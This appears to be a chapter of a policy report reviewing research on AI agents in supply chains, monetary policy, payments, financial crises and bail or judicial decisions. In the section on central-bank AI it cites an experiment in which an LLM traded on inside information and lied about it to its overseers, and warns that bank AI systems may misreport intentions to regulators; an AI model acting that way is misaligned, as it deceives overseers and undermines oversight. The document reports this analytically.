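Joo, Cheon and Lee tested how agents respond to a warning that may turn out to be wrong, in a setting close to the port example. A port lies between an overseas factory and an importer, who supplies a wholesaler, who supplies a retailer. Customers buy four units a day on average. On day 11, all four firms learn that there is a 50% chance a typhoon will close the port from day 17 to day 19. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. Orders take four days to arrive, so only those the importer places by day 12 can get through before the port closes. (Real storm forecasts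 vary in accuracy, but the simulated ones state the true odds.)

The researchers compared the agents with a simple formula. Each day, a firm adds up its stock on hand and on order, subtracts its backlog, and orders enough to reach a fixed target. During a warning, the importer raises its target by the expected loss:

$$0.5 \times 3 \text{ days} \times 4 \text{ units a day} = 6 \text{ units}.$$

This buffer is a reference point, and it was larger than the cheapest one. Across 1,000 simulated demand sequences, a buffer half that size lowered the average cost by about 1%, the full buffer barely changed it, and a buffer four times as large raised it by about 17%. When all four firms added a buffer, the warning never lowered costs, because the wholesaler and retailer drained the importer's stock just before the port closed.

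The researchers then ran the chain with each of four recent models, on ten of the demand sequences.

| Who placed the orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered, days 11–15 | Change in average cost due to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with 6-unit buffer | 593 | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | +61.9 |
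| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | +169.4 |

The extra units count orders by all four firms in cases where the update raised the odds of closure. The formula's total is more than 6 because the buffer grows after the update and the factory passes on the importer's extra orders. When the update lowered the odds, Opus ordered almost four times as much extra stock as the formula. The warning raised the average cost of every LLM chain. It raised costs for Opus and Sonnet on all ten demand sequences, while the smaller increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. Even when the port closed, the warning left no LLM chain better off on average.

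Sonnet's main problem was timing. It placed only 27% of its extra orders on days 11 and 12, when they could still help, and it ordered more during the closure than it would have without a warning. Its wholesaler kept ordering from an importer that couldn't restock, so the importer's backlog tripled. Sonnet's orders also accounted for at most 27% of the stock already on order, even less than those of Sterman's human players, while the other models' orders accounted for between 47% and 90%.

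These results come from one prompt at a low reasoning setting, and stronger models might do better. Still, all four models' orders varied less than customer purchases in normal weather. A ministry that had watched them through a calm year would have seen no bullwhip effect and learned very little about how they would respond to a storm.

### Letting AI write the formula

In normal weather, all four LLM chains cost less than a rule that imitates human players, which cost 1,284. But they cost between 4% and 77% more than a formula simple enough to work out on a calculator. The agents also had little advantage over simple rules in other tests. On an inventory benchmark in *SabreAgent* (2026), GPT-5 Mini scored 0.460 when it placed orders itself, compared with 0.445 for a standard formula and 0.866 for a policy computed with knowledge of the future. In Amar's game, the chains run by LLMs scored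 lower overall than those run by scripted rules in five of six comparisons.

AI may be more useful for designing an ordering rule than for placing each order. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) described types of inventory problem to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it to write a general ordering rule as code before it had seen the test cases. In 32 of the 34 cases, the rule matched or beat the best method in the paper the cases came from.

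People can inspect such a rule before using it, and if it has no random steps, it always gives the same order for the same inputs. That removes the run-to-run instability and makes the system more like the hand-coded type, which is easier to oversee. However, Baek gave the model an exact objective and every parameter. When Baek asked for a single rule to cover a very broad class of queueing problems, the result was much worse.

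### Alerts, hoarding and shared information

In the antibiotic example, the ministry must decide when to tell hospitals about a shortage. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulates this choice with LLMs playing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), two to ten competing manufacturers, and a group of hospitals that buys as one. Each round lasts a quarter. When a rival's production fails, a manufacturer can pay to expand, but the new capacity arrives a quarter later and may no longer be needed. The hospitals can buy more than their patients need and store the rest. The FDA agent can only make announcements.

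When the FDA agent warned of possible shortages instead of waiting for confirmation, stockpiling rose from 7.7% to 16.9% and total supply hardly changed. Overstocking costs hospitals little, but a manufacturer that expands for a shortage that never happens loses its investment. Making no announcements also worked poorly, with simulated shortages lasting 19.1% longer than the real ones, compared with 4.5% longer when the agent announced confirmed shortages.

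The direction of these effects is plausible, but the estimates of their size are unreliable. Cui and colleagues tested early warnings on cases in which their simulated shortages ended about 35% sooner than the real ones. The result on announcements came from GPT-4o. With other models, the same simulation produced shortages that ranged from 36% too short to 19% too long, a wider range than the effect of the announcements.

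Sharing information within the chain looks more promising. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek and GPT models played the beer game with a known pattern of demand, and the bullwhip effect still appeared. Giving a stronger model to one firm above the retailer lowered that firm's costs but raised the chain's total costs. This is not very surprising, because each agent's task was to minimise its own costs. When all the firms could see each other's stock and backlogs, orders became steadier. With DeepSeek-V3, for instance, the median variance fell from 18.7 to 11.1.

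Firms rarely want to share everything, so *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, tested letting only two neighbouring firms share data. The benefits were comparable to those of full sharing, but the paper is short, uses older open models and gives little detail on how large the benefits were. Long and colleagues, by contrast, found that information about inventories helped their agents little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. Differences in models and prompts may explain the disagreement, but a ministry couldn't assume that pooling stock data would help whichever agent it bought.

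### From beer to antibiotics

The biggest difference between the beer game and public supply is that the game's costs mean the same thing to everyone. With holding costs of 0.50 and backlog costs of 1.00, a firm does best to accept a shortage about a third of the time, since $0.5/(0.5+1.0) = 1/3$. If a missing dose were 100 times as costly as a stored one, the figure would be about 1%. Some of what Joo and colleagues count as overreaction might then be prudent. When the update raised the odds of a port closure and the port did close, Sol's extra stock added 54.8 in holding costs and saved 49.2 in backlog costs, so a slightly higher backlog cost would have made it worthwhile. Sonnet's response would have been wrong at almost any backlog cost, because it left more customers waiting.

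No simulation can supply that price, or the weights for different hospitals. The games also have only one product, while a real ministry might have to choose between antibiotics and insulin for the last space on a truck. Customers in the beer game wait for late deliveries, which a patient with sepsis can't do.

Suppliers and buyers are also more honest in most of these games than they would be in a real shortage. The factory can eventually fill every order, so nobody gains by exaggerating, and any data that firms share are true. But when a ministry rations by need, hospitals gain by claiming greater need. Only the drug-shortage simulation gives manufacturers much room for strategy, and even there the hospitals buy as a single group, so they can't compete for doses.

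The beer game may understate what AI could do for a government in one respect, because its agents have to guess what is happening elsewhere, while a central system with access to every warehouse could plan all the orders together. But central control could spread the same mistake everywhere. Joo and colleagues used one model for all four firms in each chain, and with three of the four models tested, every firm stocked up at once, including those that didn't depend directly on the port. A ministry that gave every hospital the same purchasing agent would run a similar risk.

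For gloves, saline and other routine supplies, the evidence favours a fixed ordering rule with firm limits on order size, perhaps written by AI and checked by pharmacists. Before letting an agent place orders, a ministry should test it many times on the same cases, include false alarms in the tests, and compare its results with those of a simple ordering formula. To find out whether hospitals would report their stock truthfully, the ministry would need to examine records from real public distribution systems.

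## Simulated monetary policy, payments and financial crises

The effects of interest-rate decisions take much longer to appear than those of stock orders, and much else changes in the meantime. Nobody can rerun the economy to see what a different decision would have done, so researchers have tested AI on central banking mostly in simulations, where it had no authority over real money.

### A rule of thumb and some learned rules

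The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets. Raising it makes borrowing more expensive, so people and firms spend less and inflation tends to fall, usually along with output and employment. In 1993 the economist John Taylor showed that a simple formula described the Federal Reserve's decisions quite well:

$$i = r^* + \pi + 0.5(\pi - \pi^*) + 0.5y.$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^*$ is the inflation target, and $y$ is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. The neutral real rate, $r^*$, is the interest rate after inflation that neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. With inflation of 4%, a target of 2%, a neutral real rate of 2% and output 1% above potential, the Taylor rule gives

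$$2 + 4 + 0.5(4-2) + 0.5(1) = 7.5\%.$$

Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, looked for a better formula for setting interest rates. Using quarterly US data from 1987 to 2007, they estimated how inflation and output respond to each other and to past interest rates. They did this once with linear equations and once with small neural networks, whose mean squared error was about a quarter lower. A simulated central bank then learned to set rates in each of these two model economies. It had no access to the equations and learned from a penalty after each quarter, equal to half the squared distance of inflation from 2% plus half the squared output gap.

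Hinterlang and Tänzer compared the resulting rules by replaying the same twenty years with the same shocks but different interest rates. They also ran the linear rules in 11 other economic models. Lower numbers in the table are better, and the last column gives the combined variability of inflation and output relative to the Taylor rule.

| Who or what set the rate | Loss in linear economy | Loss in neural-network economy | Variability in 11 other models |
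|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve (actual) | 1.91 | 1.91 | – |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 | 1.00 |
| Taylor rule with double weight on output | 2.21 | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| Linear rule learned in linear economy | 1.80 | – | 0.88 |
| Linear rule learned in neural-network economy | – | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| The same, also using last quarter's data | – | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| Nonlinear rule | – | 1.04 | not tested |
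| The same, also using last quarter's data | – | 1.08 | not tested |

The paper's main claims are that, in the neural-network economy, learned linear rules reduced the loss by over 35% compared with the Fed's actual record, and learned nonlinear rules by over 43%. The gain over a good simple rule is smaller, because doubling the weight on output in Taylor's formula already achieves about 70% of the best learned rule's improvement. In the linear economy, the best learned rule beat the Fed by only 6%.

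The two economies also produced very different advice, although both come from the same data. With inflation at 4% and output 1% above potential, the rule learned in the linear economy sets a rate of 11.7%, while the simplest one learned in the neural-network economy sets 7.0%. Oddly, higher interest rates raise inflation in the neural-network economy whenever output is below potential. The Taylor rule scored so badly there because, when output fell below potential, it set a higher rate than the version with double weight on output, which pushed inflation up and output further down. Hinterlang and Tänzer trace some of the odd behaviour to the 1990s, when output recovered while inflation fell, partly because computers got cheaper. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish such a coincidence from a lasting feature of the economy, so it may well base a policy on it.

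The results from the other models support this worry. Hinterlang and Tänzer tested two linear rules learned in the neural-network economy. The rule with the lower loss in that economy did 11% worse than the Taylor rule in the other models, while the second rule did 19% better. They couldn't run the nonlinear rules in these models, so the evidence for the largest gains comes from a single estimated economy.

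### When people respond to the rule

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that equations estimated under one policy may stop holding under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Suppose a central bank has always let half of any excess inflation persist into the next year. When inflation is 4% and the target is 2%, workers expect 3% next year and bargain for wages to match, which helps push inflation to 3%. A statistician would conclude from the data that half of excess inflation persists. If the bank now adopts a rule that reliably brings inflation back to 2% within a year, workers will come to expect 2%, and the statistician's equation will be wrong, because the persistence was partly a result of the old policy.

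Hinterlang and Tänzer assume that their equations stay fixed whatever rule the bank follows, so the Lucas critique applies directly. They reply that the effect should be small, because the Fed was already more or less targeting inflation in this period and they change only how it did so. This is reasonable for a rule close to the Fed's own behaviour, but less convincing for the nonlinear rules, one of which moves the interest rate more than any other rule and takes it to zero in 2002 and 2003. People would probably have noticed a rule that improved the outcome by 43% and changed their behaviour in response.

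In most of the 11 other models, households and firms form their expectations with the new rule in mind, so these models test whether a rule still works once people adjust to it. The linear rule that did 19% better passed that test on average. The nonlinear rules have the further problem of being hard to explain to the public, as Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge. If wage bargainers can't tell what the central bank will do, their expectations may not settle where the bank wants them.

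An AI system couldn't avoid the problem by learning from the real economy. Each training run in the Bundesbank study could last up to 500 episodes of 50 quarters, or 6,250 simulated years. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds that methods across the field also depend on accurate simulators, and that small changes in the methods' settings can ruin the results.

More sophisticated algorithms don't necessarily help. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, Feinstein and Chen, 2025) compared nine reinforcement-learning approaches in an economy estimated from US data for 1955 to 2025. The best was basic Q-learning, which keeps a table of 1,512 situations and a running estimate of how well lowering the interest rate by half a point, holding it or raising it by half a point works in each. Its average loss was 11.3 per quarter,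 compared with 12.4 for both a deep neural network and the Taylor rule. Its results also varied less between runs.

Q-learning's lead over the neural network was small, though, at under a fifth of a standard deviation, which Wang and colleagues call negligible. Never changing the rate, for up to twenty years, had a loss of 12.9, only 4% worse than the Taylor rule, so interest rates evidently do very little in this simulated economy. One likely reason is that central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation appear together in the data, and a simple regression understates how much the rates helped. Wang and colleagues also trained and tested every method in the same fixed model, so their ranking only shows which algorithm was best in that model. Q-learning's coarse table may have suited an economy with four variables.

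### Predicting a committee and improving on it

Other researchers have tried to simulate the people who set interest rates. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) first simulated one meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, the Fed's rate-setting body. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) extended the simulation to all 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. Twelve agents running on GPT-4o each play a real committee member, with a biography, known policy leanings and the economic data available at the time. They discuss the economy and then the rate, the chair proposes a figure, and they vote. If a majority dissents, the outcome is the median of the rates they prefer.

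The simulated committee's rate differed from the Fed's actual rate by 8.3 basis points on average (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points). In the 74 meetings where the Fed changed the rate, the average error was 12.8 basis points, compared with 37.0 for a guess of no change. These are good predictions, but having the actual current rate and the Fed's last statement before each meeting makes the agents' task easier.

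GPT-4o could also recall the Fed's decision for 97% of the meetings when asked directly. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that the agents weren't relying on memory, since the average error was about the same for the 22 meetings after the model's training data ended as for earlier ones. Forecasts made before the event are more convincing evidence, but the first two were wrong. They predicted a cut in April 2026 and a rise in June 2026, and the Fed held rates both times. A corrected version gets both right, but only in hindsight.

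Even perfect predictions wouldn't show that AI can set rates well, because the score measures agreement with the Fed. In January 2022, with inflation around 7%, the simulated committee chose a rate of 0.42%, while the Fed left it at about 0.125%. This counts as one of the simulation's 12 worst errors, although many economists now think the Fed raised rates too late. Judging whether the agents' choice was better would require an estimate of how inflation and unemployment would have responded to an earlier rise. That estimate requires a model of the economy, which is again subject to the Lucas critique.

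The simulation is more useful for studying how a committee of AI agents might go wrong. Discussion made the agents agree more but didn't make them more accurate. Removing parts of the discussion raised dissent by about 40%, and the average error without discussion was 8.0 basis points. A government that had several copies of a model debate a decision might therefore get more agreement without a better answer.

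Kazinnik and Sinclair also simulated a president who demands an interest rate cut of one percentage point. When the president secretly controlled the chair, the other members voted the proposal down and left the rate unchanged. When the president campaigned in public, without giving any economic information, the members' preferred rates moved by about a tenth of the amount demanded. The effect was similar when the president demanded a rise. Real officials may also yield to this kind of pressure, but with AI agents, anyone who can get text in front of them has a way to influence the rate.

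### Someone has to set the weights

Suppose inflation is 4% and unemployment is 5.5%, one point above the 4.5% that the economy can sustain. Everyone accepts the same forecast. If the central bank holds the rate, both figures stay where they are. If it raises the rate, inflation falls to 3% and unemployment rises to 6.5%. The bank wants to minimise

$$(\pi - 2)^2 + \lambda (u - 4.5)^2,$$

where $u$ is unemployment and $\lambda$ is the weight on unemployment relative to inflation. Holding gives a loss of $4 + \lambda$, and raising gives $1 + 4\lambda$. Raising is better if $\lambda$ is below 1, and holding is better if it is above 1.

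Published studies differ enough in the weight they give unemployment, $\lambda$, to reverse this choice. Wang and colleagues use a $\lambda$ of 0.5, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. With that weight the bank should raise the rate, because raising it gives a loss of 3 and holding it gives 4.5. Hinterlang and Tänzer weight inflation and the output gap equally. They cite a conversion in which one point of unemployment corresponds to two points of output, and because the gaps are squared, their $\lambda$ is 4. With that weight the bank should hold the rate, for a loss of 8 rather than 17.

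An AI system's choice of policy can also depend on how far ahead it looks. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) scored hand-picked interest rate changes in simulated economies over a short period. Cutting rates in a recession worsened the score, and a larger cut worsened it more, because the benefits of a cut can take several quarters to arrive. An AI trained on such a score could learn that doing nothing is safest. They also report that the relative weights on inflation and output can determine whether raising rates helps when inflation is high and output is falling. However, the rate changes they list differ in size as well as in weights, so the weights alone may not explain the result.

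Legislatures often set a central bank's aims without saying exactly how to weigh them, so in practice the committee's members decide. Kazinnik and Sinclair gave three simulated committees identical data showing rising unemployment and stubborn inflation. Over four meetings, the committee with the actual mid-2026 membership cut rates by 66 basis points. A committee with four of its twelve seats given to past members who worried more about inflation raised rates by 43 basis points, and one with four seats given to members who worried more about jobs cut them by 124. In a simulation of the 2021–22 price surge, telling the committee to care only about inflation raised the rate by only about 6 basis points per meeting. These experiments aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the agents' assigned personalities can matter more than the official objective, in which case whoever wrote those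 personalities for a real system would be making monetary policy.

### Managing cash for payments

Payment systems look better suited to AI, because the aims are clearer and feedback arrives within the day. Large banks pay each other through systems that settle each payment individually and immediately. To make a payment, a bank needs cash in its central bank account, which comes from payments it has received or from borrowing against collateral. Each bank has to weigh the expense of holding more cash against the payment delays caused by holding too little.

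Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, gave OpenAI's o3 three versions of this problem without special training. The model only gave advice. In the simplest version, a bank has \$10, two \$1 payments are waiting, and an urgent \$10 payment may come up in the next period. The model recommended delaying both small payments in all ten runs. In another version, the waiting payments are \$1 and \$2, and the bank has a 90% chance of receiving \$2. The model recommended sending only the \$1 payment in nine of ten runs.

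The hardest version covers three periods and has explicit costs for cash, delays and late borrowing. The bank has to pay out \$5 in the first period and will probably have to pay \$10 in the second. It has a 99% chance of receiving \$5 in each. The model set aside \$5 at the start in eight runs out of ten. Aldasoro and Desai conclude that consistency weakens as scenarios grow more complex. That is plausible and matches the erratic ordering of the supply-chain agents, but a drop from ten runs to eight could easily be due to chance.

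The model's consistent answers could still rest on poor reasoning. In the simplest version, it delayed both small payments every time, even when the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.5%. Delaying \$2 for certain to avoid a 0.5% chance of delaying \$10 makes sense only if a delayed urgent dollar is about 40 times as costly as an ordinary one, and the prompt gave no costs. In the hardest version, \$5 is a sensible answer, but the model's explanation was wrong. It put the chance of a shortfall at 0.045%, counting only the case where both incoming payments fail. One failure is enough, so the real chance is about 1.8%. The mistake didn't affect the answer here, but it would matter if the model used the same reasoning to decide how much cash a bank needs to survive a bad day.

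The experiments include no human cash managers for comparison, and they test one bank at a time. If every bank used a very cautious agent, each would hold back payments while waiting for the others, and payments could stall across the system. A central bank would need to test many agents together before allowing them to move money. In a separate exercise, an agent completed an online form of similar decisions on its own and tended to refer suspicious cases to a person, such as a client whose payments are normally \$1 million to \$5 million suddenly sending several of \$50 million. This suggests that AI could reasonably handle routine payments under fixed limits while people decide the unusual ones.

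### How AI could speed up a run

Private banks and investors are adopting AI whatever central banks do, and that changes the crises central banks have to manage. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model a crisis as each investor's choice between staying and running, where running means selling assets or withdrawing money. The financial system can survive if up to a fraction $\theta$ of investors run. Staying always costs $c$ but brings in $b$ only if the system survives. Running pays zero either way.

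Each investor has to guess what the others will do. At the tipping point, an investor has no idea how many will run and treats every fraction from none to all as equally likely. The chance that the system survives is then $\theta$, so staying is worth $b\theta - c$ on average. Investors run when this is negative, which means that a crisis occurs whenever $\theta$ is below

$$\theta^* = \frac{c}{b}.$$

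With $b = 10$ and $c = 4$, the threshold is 0.4. A system that could survive the loss of 35% of its investors will collapse, even though it would have survived if all of them had stayed.

In the model, AI gives investors more precise information, which leaves the threshold unchanged but makes their behaviour more uniform. When information is vague, a few investors run from a sound system and a few stay in a failing one, whereas precise information leads all of them to stay when the system is above the threshold and run when it is below. AI systems also tend to use similar data and designs. When investors rely heavily enough on the same public signal, there is no longer a single threshold, and the same system may survive or collapse depending on what investors expect each other to do.

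AI is also fast, and this raises the threshold itself. Suppose a human who tries to run gets out in time with probability $p$, while an AI always does, and a fraction $\mu$ of investors use AI. Even if everybody tries to run, the fraction that gets out is only $(1-\mu)p + \mu$. An investor at the tipping point now treats every amount up to that maximum as equally likely, and the threshold becomes

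$$\theta^* = \frac{c}{b}\left[(1-\mu)p + \mu\right].$$

If $p$ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 when no investors use AI, 0.3 when half do, and 0.4 when all do. It rises because humans who were too slow to exit had been protecting the system.

The model shows the direction of these effects but not their size, since Danielsson and Uthemann don't estimate $p$ or any other quantity from data. The speed effect also doesn't depend on intelligence, since a banking app that lets customers withdraw money in seconds would have the same effect. The danger is still worrying because it would be hard to see in advance. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to absorb small shocks and amplify large ones, so regulators would see calmer markets for years and might conclude that AI had made the system safer, just as the supply-chain agents looked steady until a typhoon warning came.

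### Should central banks respond with their own AI?

Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises that once unfolded over days or weeks to take minutes or hours, too fast for officials to meet and agree on a response. Their 2025 policy brief, *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, adds that private AI systems will take the central bank's readiness into account. If they judge it unprepared, pulling out early becomes the safer choice, so a central bank's slowness makes a crisis more likely even if it has made no other mistake.

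Danielsson and Uthemann therefore want authorities to have their own AI systems, linked directly to those of private firms. A regulator's system could ask every bank's system how it would respond to a fall in bond prices, add up the answers, send back the result and ask again. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people, but AI could do it faster and over more rounds. However, a bank's system may have reason to say that it would stay when it would actually run, just as a hospital has reason to exaggerate its needs. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which an LLM was told to make profits and obey securities law, but traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. Regulators would have to check the answers against what firms did in past periods of stress.

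Some researchers interested in AI don't believe it can solve the problem of financial crises. Every crisis differs from the last, partly because regulators guard against a repeat and trouble then builds up where they aren't looking. Before 2008, much of the necessary data didn't exist, and the law prevented authorities from combining much of what did. Nobody knows in advance how politicians and central bankers will react to a crisis. Because AI earns trust on routine tasks, institutions may start using it for decisions for which it lacks the information, and it would then be least reliable when the stakes are highest.

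Danielsson and Uthemann describe AI as good at recognising patterns in past data and poor at anything unprecedented. That part of their argument is dated, because it understates what current models can do. The missing information is a more lasting problem, because a better model can't read records that nobody kept or predict a decision that a finance minister hasn't yet made.

Despite their doubts about AI, they argue that waiting for human approval could make a fast crisis worse, and they propose emergency lending that starts automatically when market indicators cross a preset level. If investors know that support will arrive once prices fall by a certain amount, they have less reason to pull their money out before prices fall further. The promise works only if officials can't easily withdraw it, which is the old argument for rules over discretion. The promise also encourages banks to take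 more risk, so the lending would need strict collateral requirements.

Danielsson and Uthemann think that central banks will probably need AI to make strategic interventions as well. This is hard to reconcile with their view that AI is least reliable in a crisis. Automatic lending needs only a trigger, a limit and good collateral, all of which officials can set and test in advance. If the trigger goes off by mistake, the central bank will usually get its money back. But deciding which banks to rescue requires information that Danielsson and Uthemann say AI will lack. That decision is also hard to reverse, and it determines who bears the losses.

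## Comparisons of AI with human judges

Unlike central banks, courts give researchers thousands of similar cases heard by different judges, with outcomes that often become known within months. How AI compares with a judge depends on the task. Courts manage caseloads by sorting filings, scheduling hearings and chasing missing documents. Judges predict, for example, whether a defendant will return for trial, and they give binding judgments with reasons that the losing side can read and appeal. Researchers have studied prediction most closely because they can check whether the defendant returned.

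### Predicting who will return to court

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In New York City, the law required judges to base this decision only on what they predicted the defendant would do if released, not on punishment. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared the judges with an algorithm trained to make the same prediction from court records. The algorithm was a statistical model built from decision trees, much simpler than an LLM, and it had no authority over real defendants.

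The comparison is hard because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges notice things that the records leave out, so jailed defendants might have behaved differently from released defendants with similar records. If judges jail people who make threats in the courtroom, for example, the jailed group may well be riskier than its records indicate.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. The courts assigned cases roughly at random, so every judge had a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released more of them. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 20 of those 90 miss their court date, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 and 16 of those 80 miss it. To test the algorithm, researchers let it choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. They know how all 90 behaved, so if eight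 of those ten missed court, only 12 of the remaining 80 did. The algorithm would then have jailed as many people as the strict judge, with four fewer missed court dates. This comparison isn't possible for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers had to try a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

Kleinberg et al. (2018) estimated that using an algorithm for bail decisions could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, while narrowing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal justice, points out that the judges struggled most with the riskiest defendants. They released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate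 as those with a 48% risk, and they were most likely to release a high-risk defendant when the current charge was minor.

Later work on the same data narrowed the claim. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the economist Ashesh Rambachan (2024) made weaker assumptions about the judges' goals and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. An algorithm did better where those mistakes occurred, but replacing the judges with the algorithm in every case was an improvement only under some views of how to weigh jailing against crime.

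The tools that courts use are also cruder than the one in the New York study. Most are point scores based on facts such as age and past convictions. A common measure of their accuracy is the chance that a random defendant who goes on to offend has a higher score than a random defendant who doesn't. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. The figures for reoffending partly reflect policing, because researchers usually count arrests or convictions, and many crimes lead to neither. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome to measure.

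Better prediction also does not settle what counts as fair. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in one group would miss court, compared with 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, a score flags 60% of the people who would miss court, and 60% of the people it flags would miss it. The score then flags 50 people in the first group, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who would have attended. In the second group it flags 20 people, eight of them wrongly, which is 10% of those who would have attended. Its flags are equally accurate in both groups, but defendants who would have attended are four times as likely to be flagged in the first. When the underlying rates differ, no imperfect score can equalise all of these measures, so someone has to choose which ones to equalise.

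### What judges did with the scores

Judges nearly always keep the final decision, so the effect of a risk score depends on how they use it. Virginia began giving judges risk scores for nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but that there was no detectable fall in incarceration or gain in public safety. In their 2019 working paper, offenders who just qualified for a recommended alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed qualifying. Judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

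Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4. Stevenson and Doleac therefore suspect that earlier studies overestimated judges' errors, because some decisions that look like bad predictions reflect a different aim. In the terms of delegation theory, a legislature that cares only about reoffending would consider a judge who spares a 19-year-old to be a biased agent, while people who think youth is an excuse would consider the score biased.

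A recommendation can also affect judges' decisions separately from the risk score it is based on. Judges in Kentucky already had risk scores when, in June 2011, the state began recommending no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The scores didn't change, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about defendants. But *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that lenient decisions rose by about 50% among cases near the cutoff. The likely reason is that a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime. This fits Niu's account of why officials avoid overriding a system. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, so the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same score widened.

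The effects of risk scores may not last. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that introducing scores in a large Texas county reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but the effect disappeared within two months. Virginia's judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. In these cases, advice mostly did not turn into authority, although theory predicts that it tends to. However, the scores were only moderately accurate and gave judges little reason to stop thinking for themselves. An LLM that is usually right and writes a persuasive draft would be a much harder test of judges' independence.

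*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random. The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency wouldn't count as a lack of skill. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm and seemed to make better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health and drug problems than their colleagues did. They were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, so a court would probably have to study its own records to identify them.

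The best evidence on whether algorithmic advice helps judges comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, run by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge received the algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of them.

| Share of cases | Judge without recommendation | Judge with recommendation |
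|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Algorithm recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and algorithm agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the algorithm slightly more often when shown its recommendation, but was no better at identifying who would miss court or commit a crime. Following the algorithm every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. The researchers gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open LLM from 2024, and following its recommendations every time would also have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

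The two studies tested somewhat different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that most overrides do harm. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, whereas the Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail about ten percentage points more often than the judge required it. A rule that strict will produce more false alarms even if it ranks defendants well. The trial is therefore good evidence against handing decisions to that rule, but weaker evidence about whether an algorithm with a better cutoff would outperform the judge.

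### LLMs as judges

LLMs are the first systems that can plausibly attempt to give judgment, which requires more than a prediction. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, whose decisions depended strongly on precedent, much like students' decisions in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but could not make GPT-4o decide more like the judges.

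Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case involved a passenger hurt in a car accident after accepting a lift from a friend. The question was which jurisdiction's law applied. Posner and Saran varied the location of the accident, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law supplied a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 answered correctly every time. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, adds that the human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made mistakes about the facts or the law.

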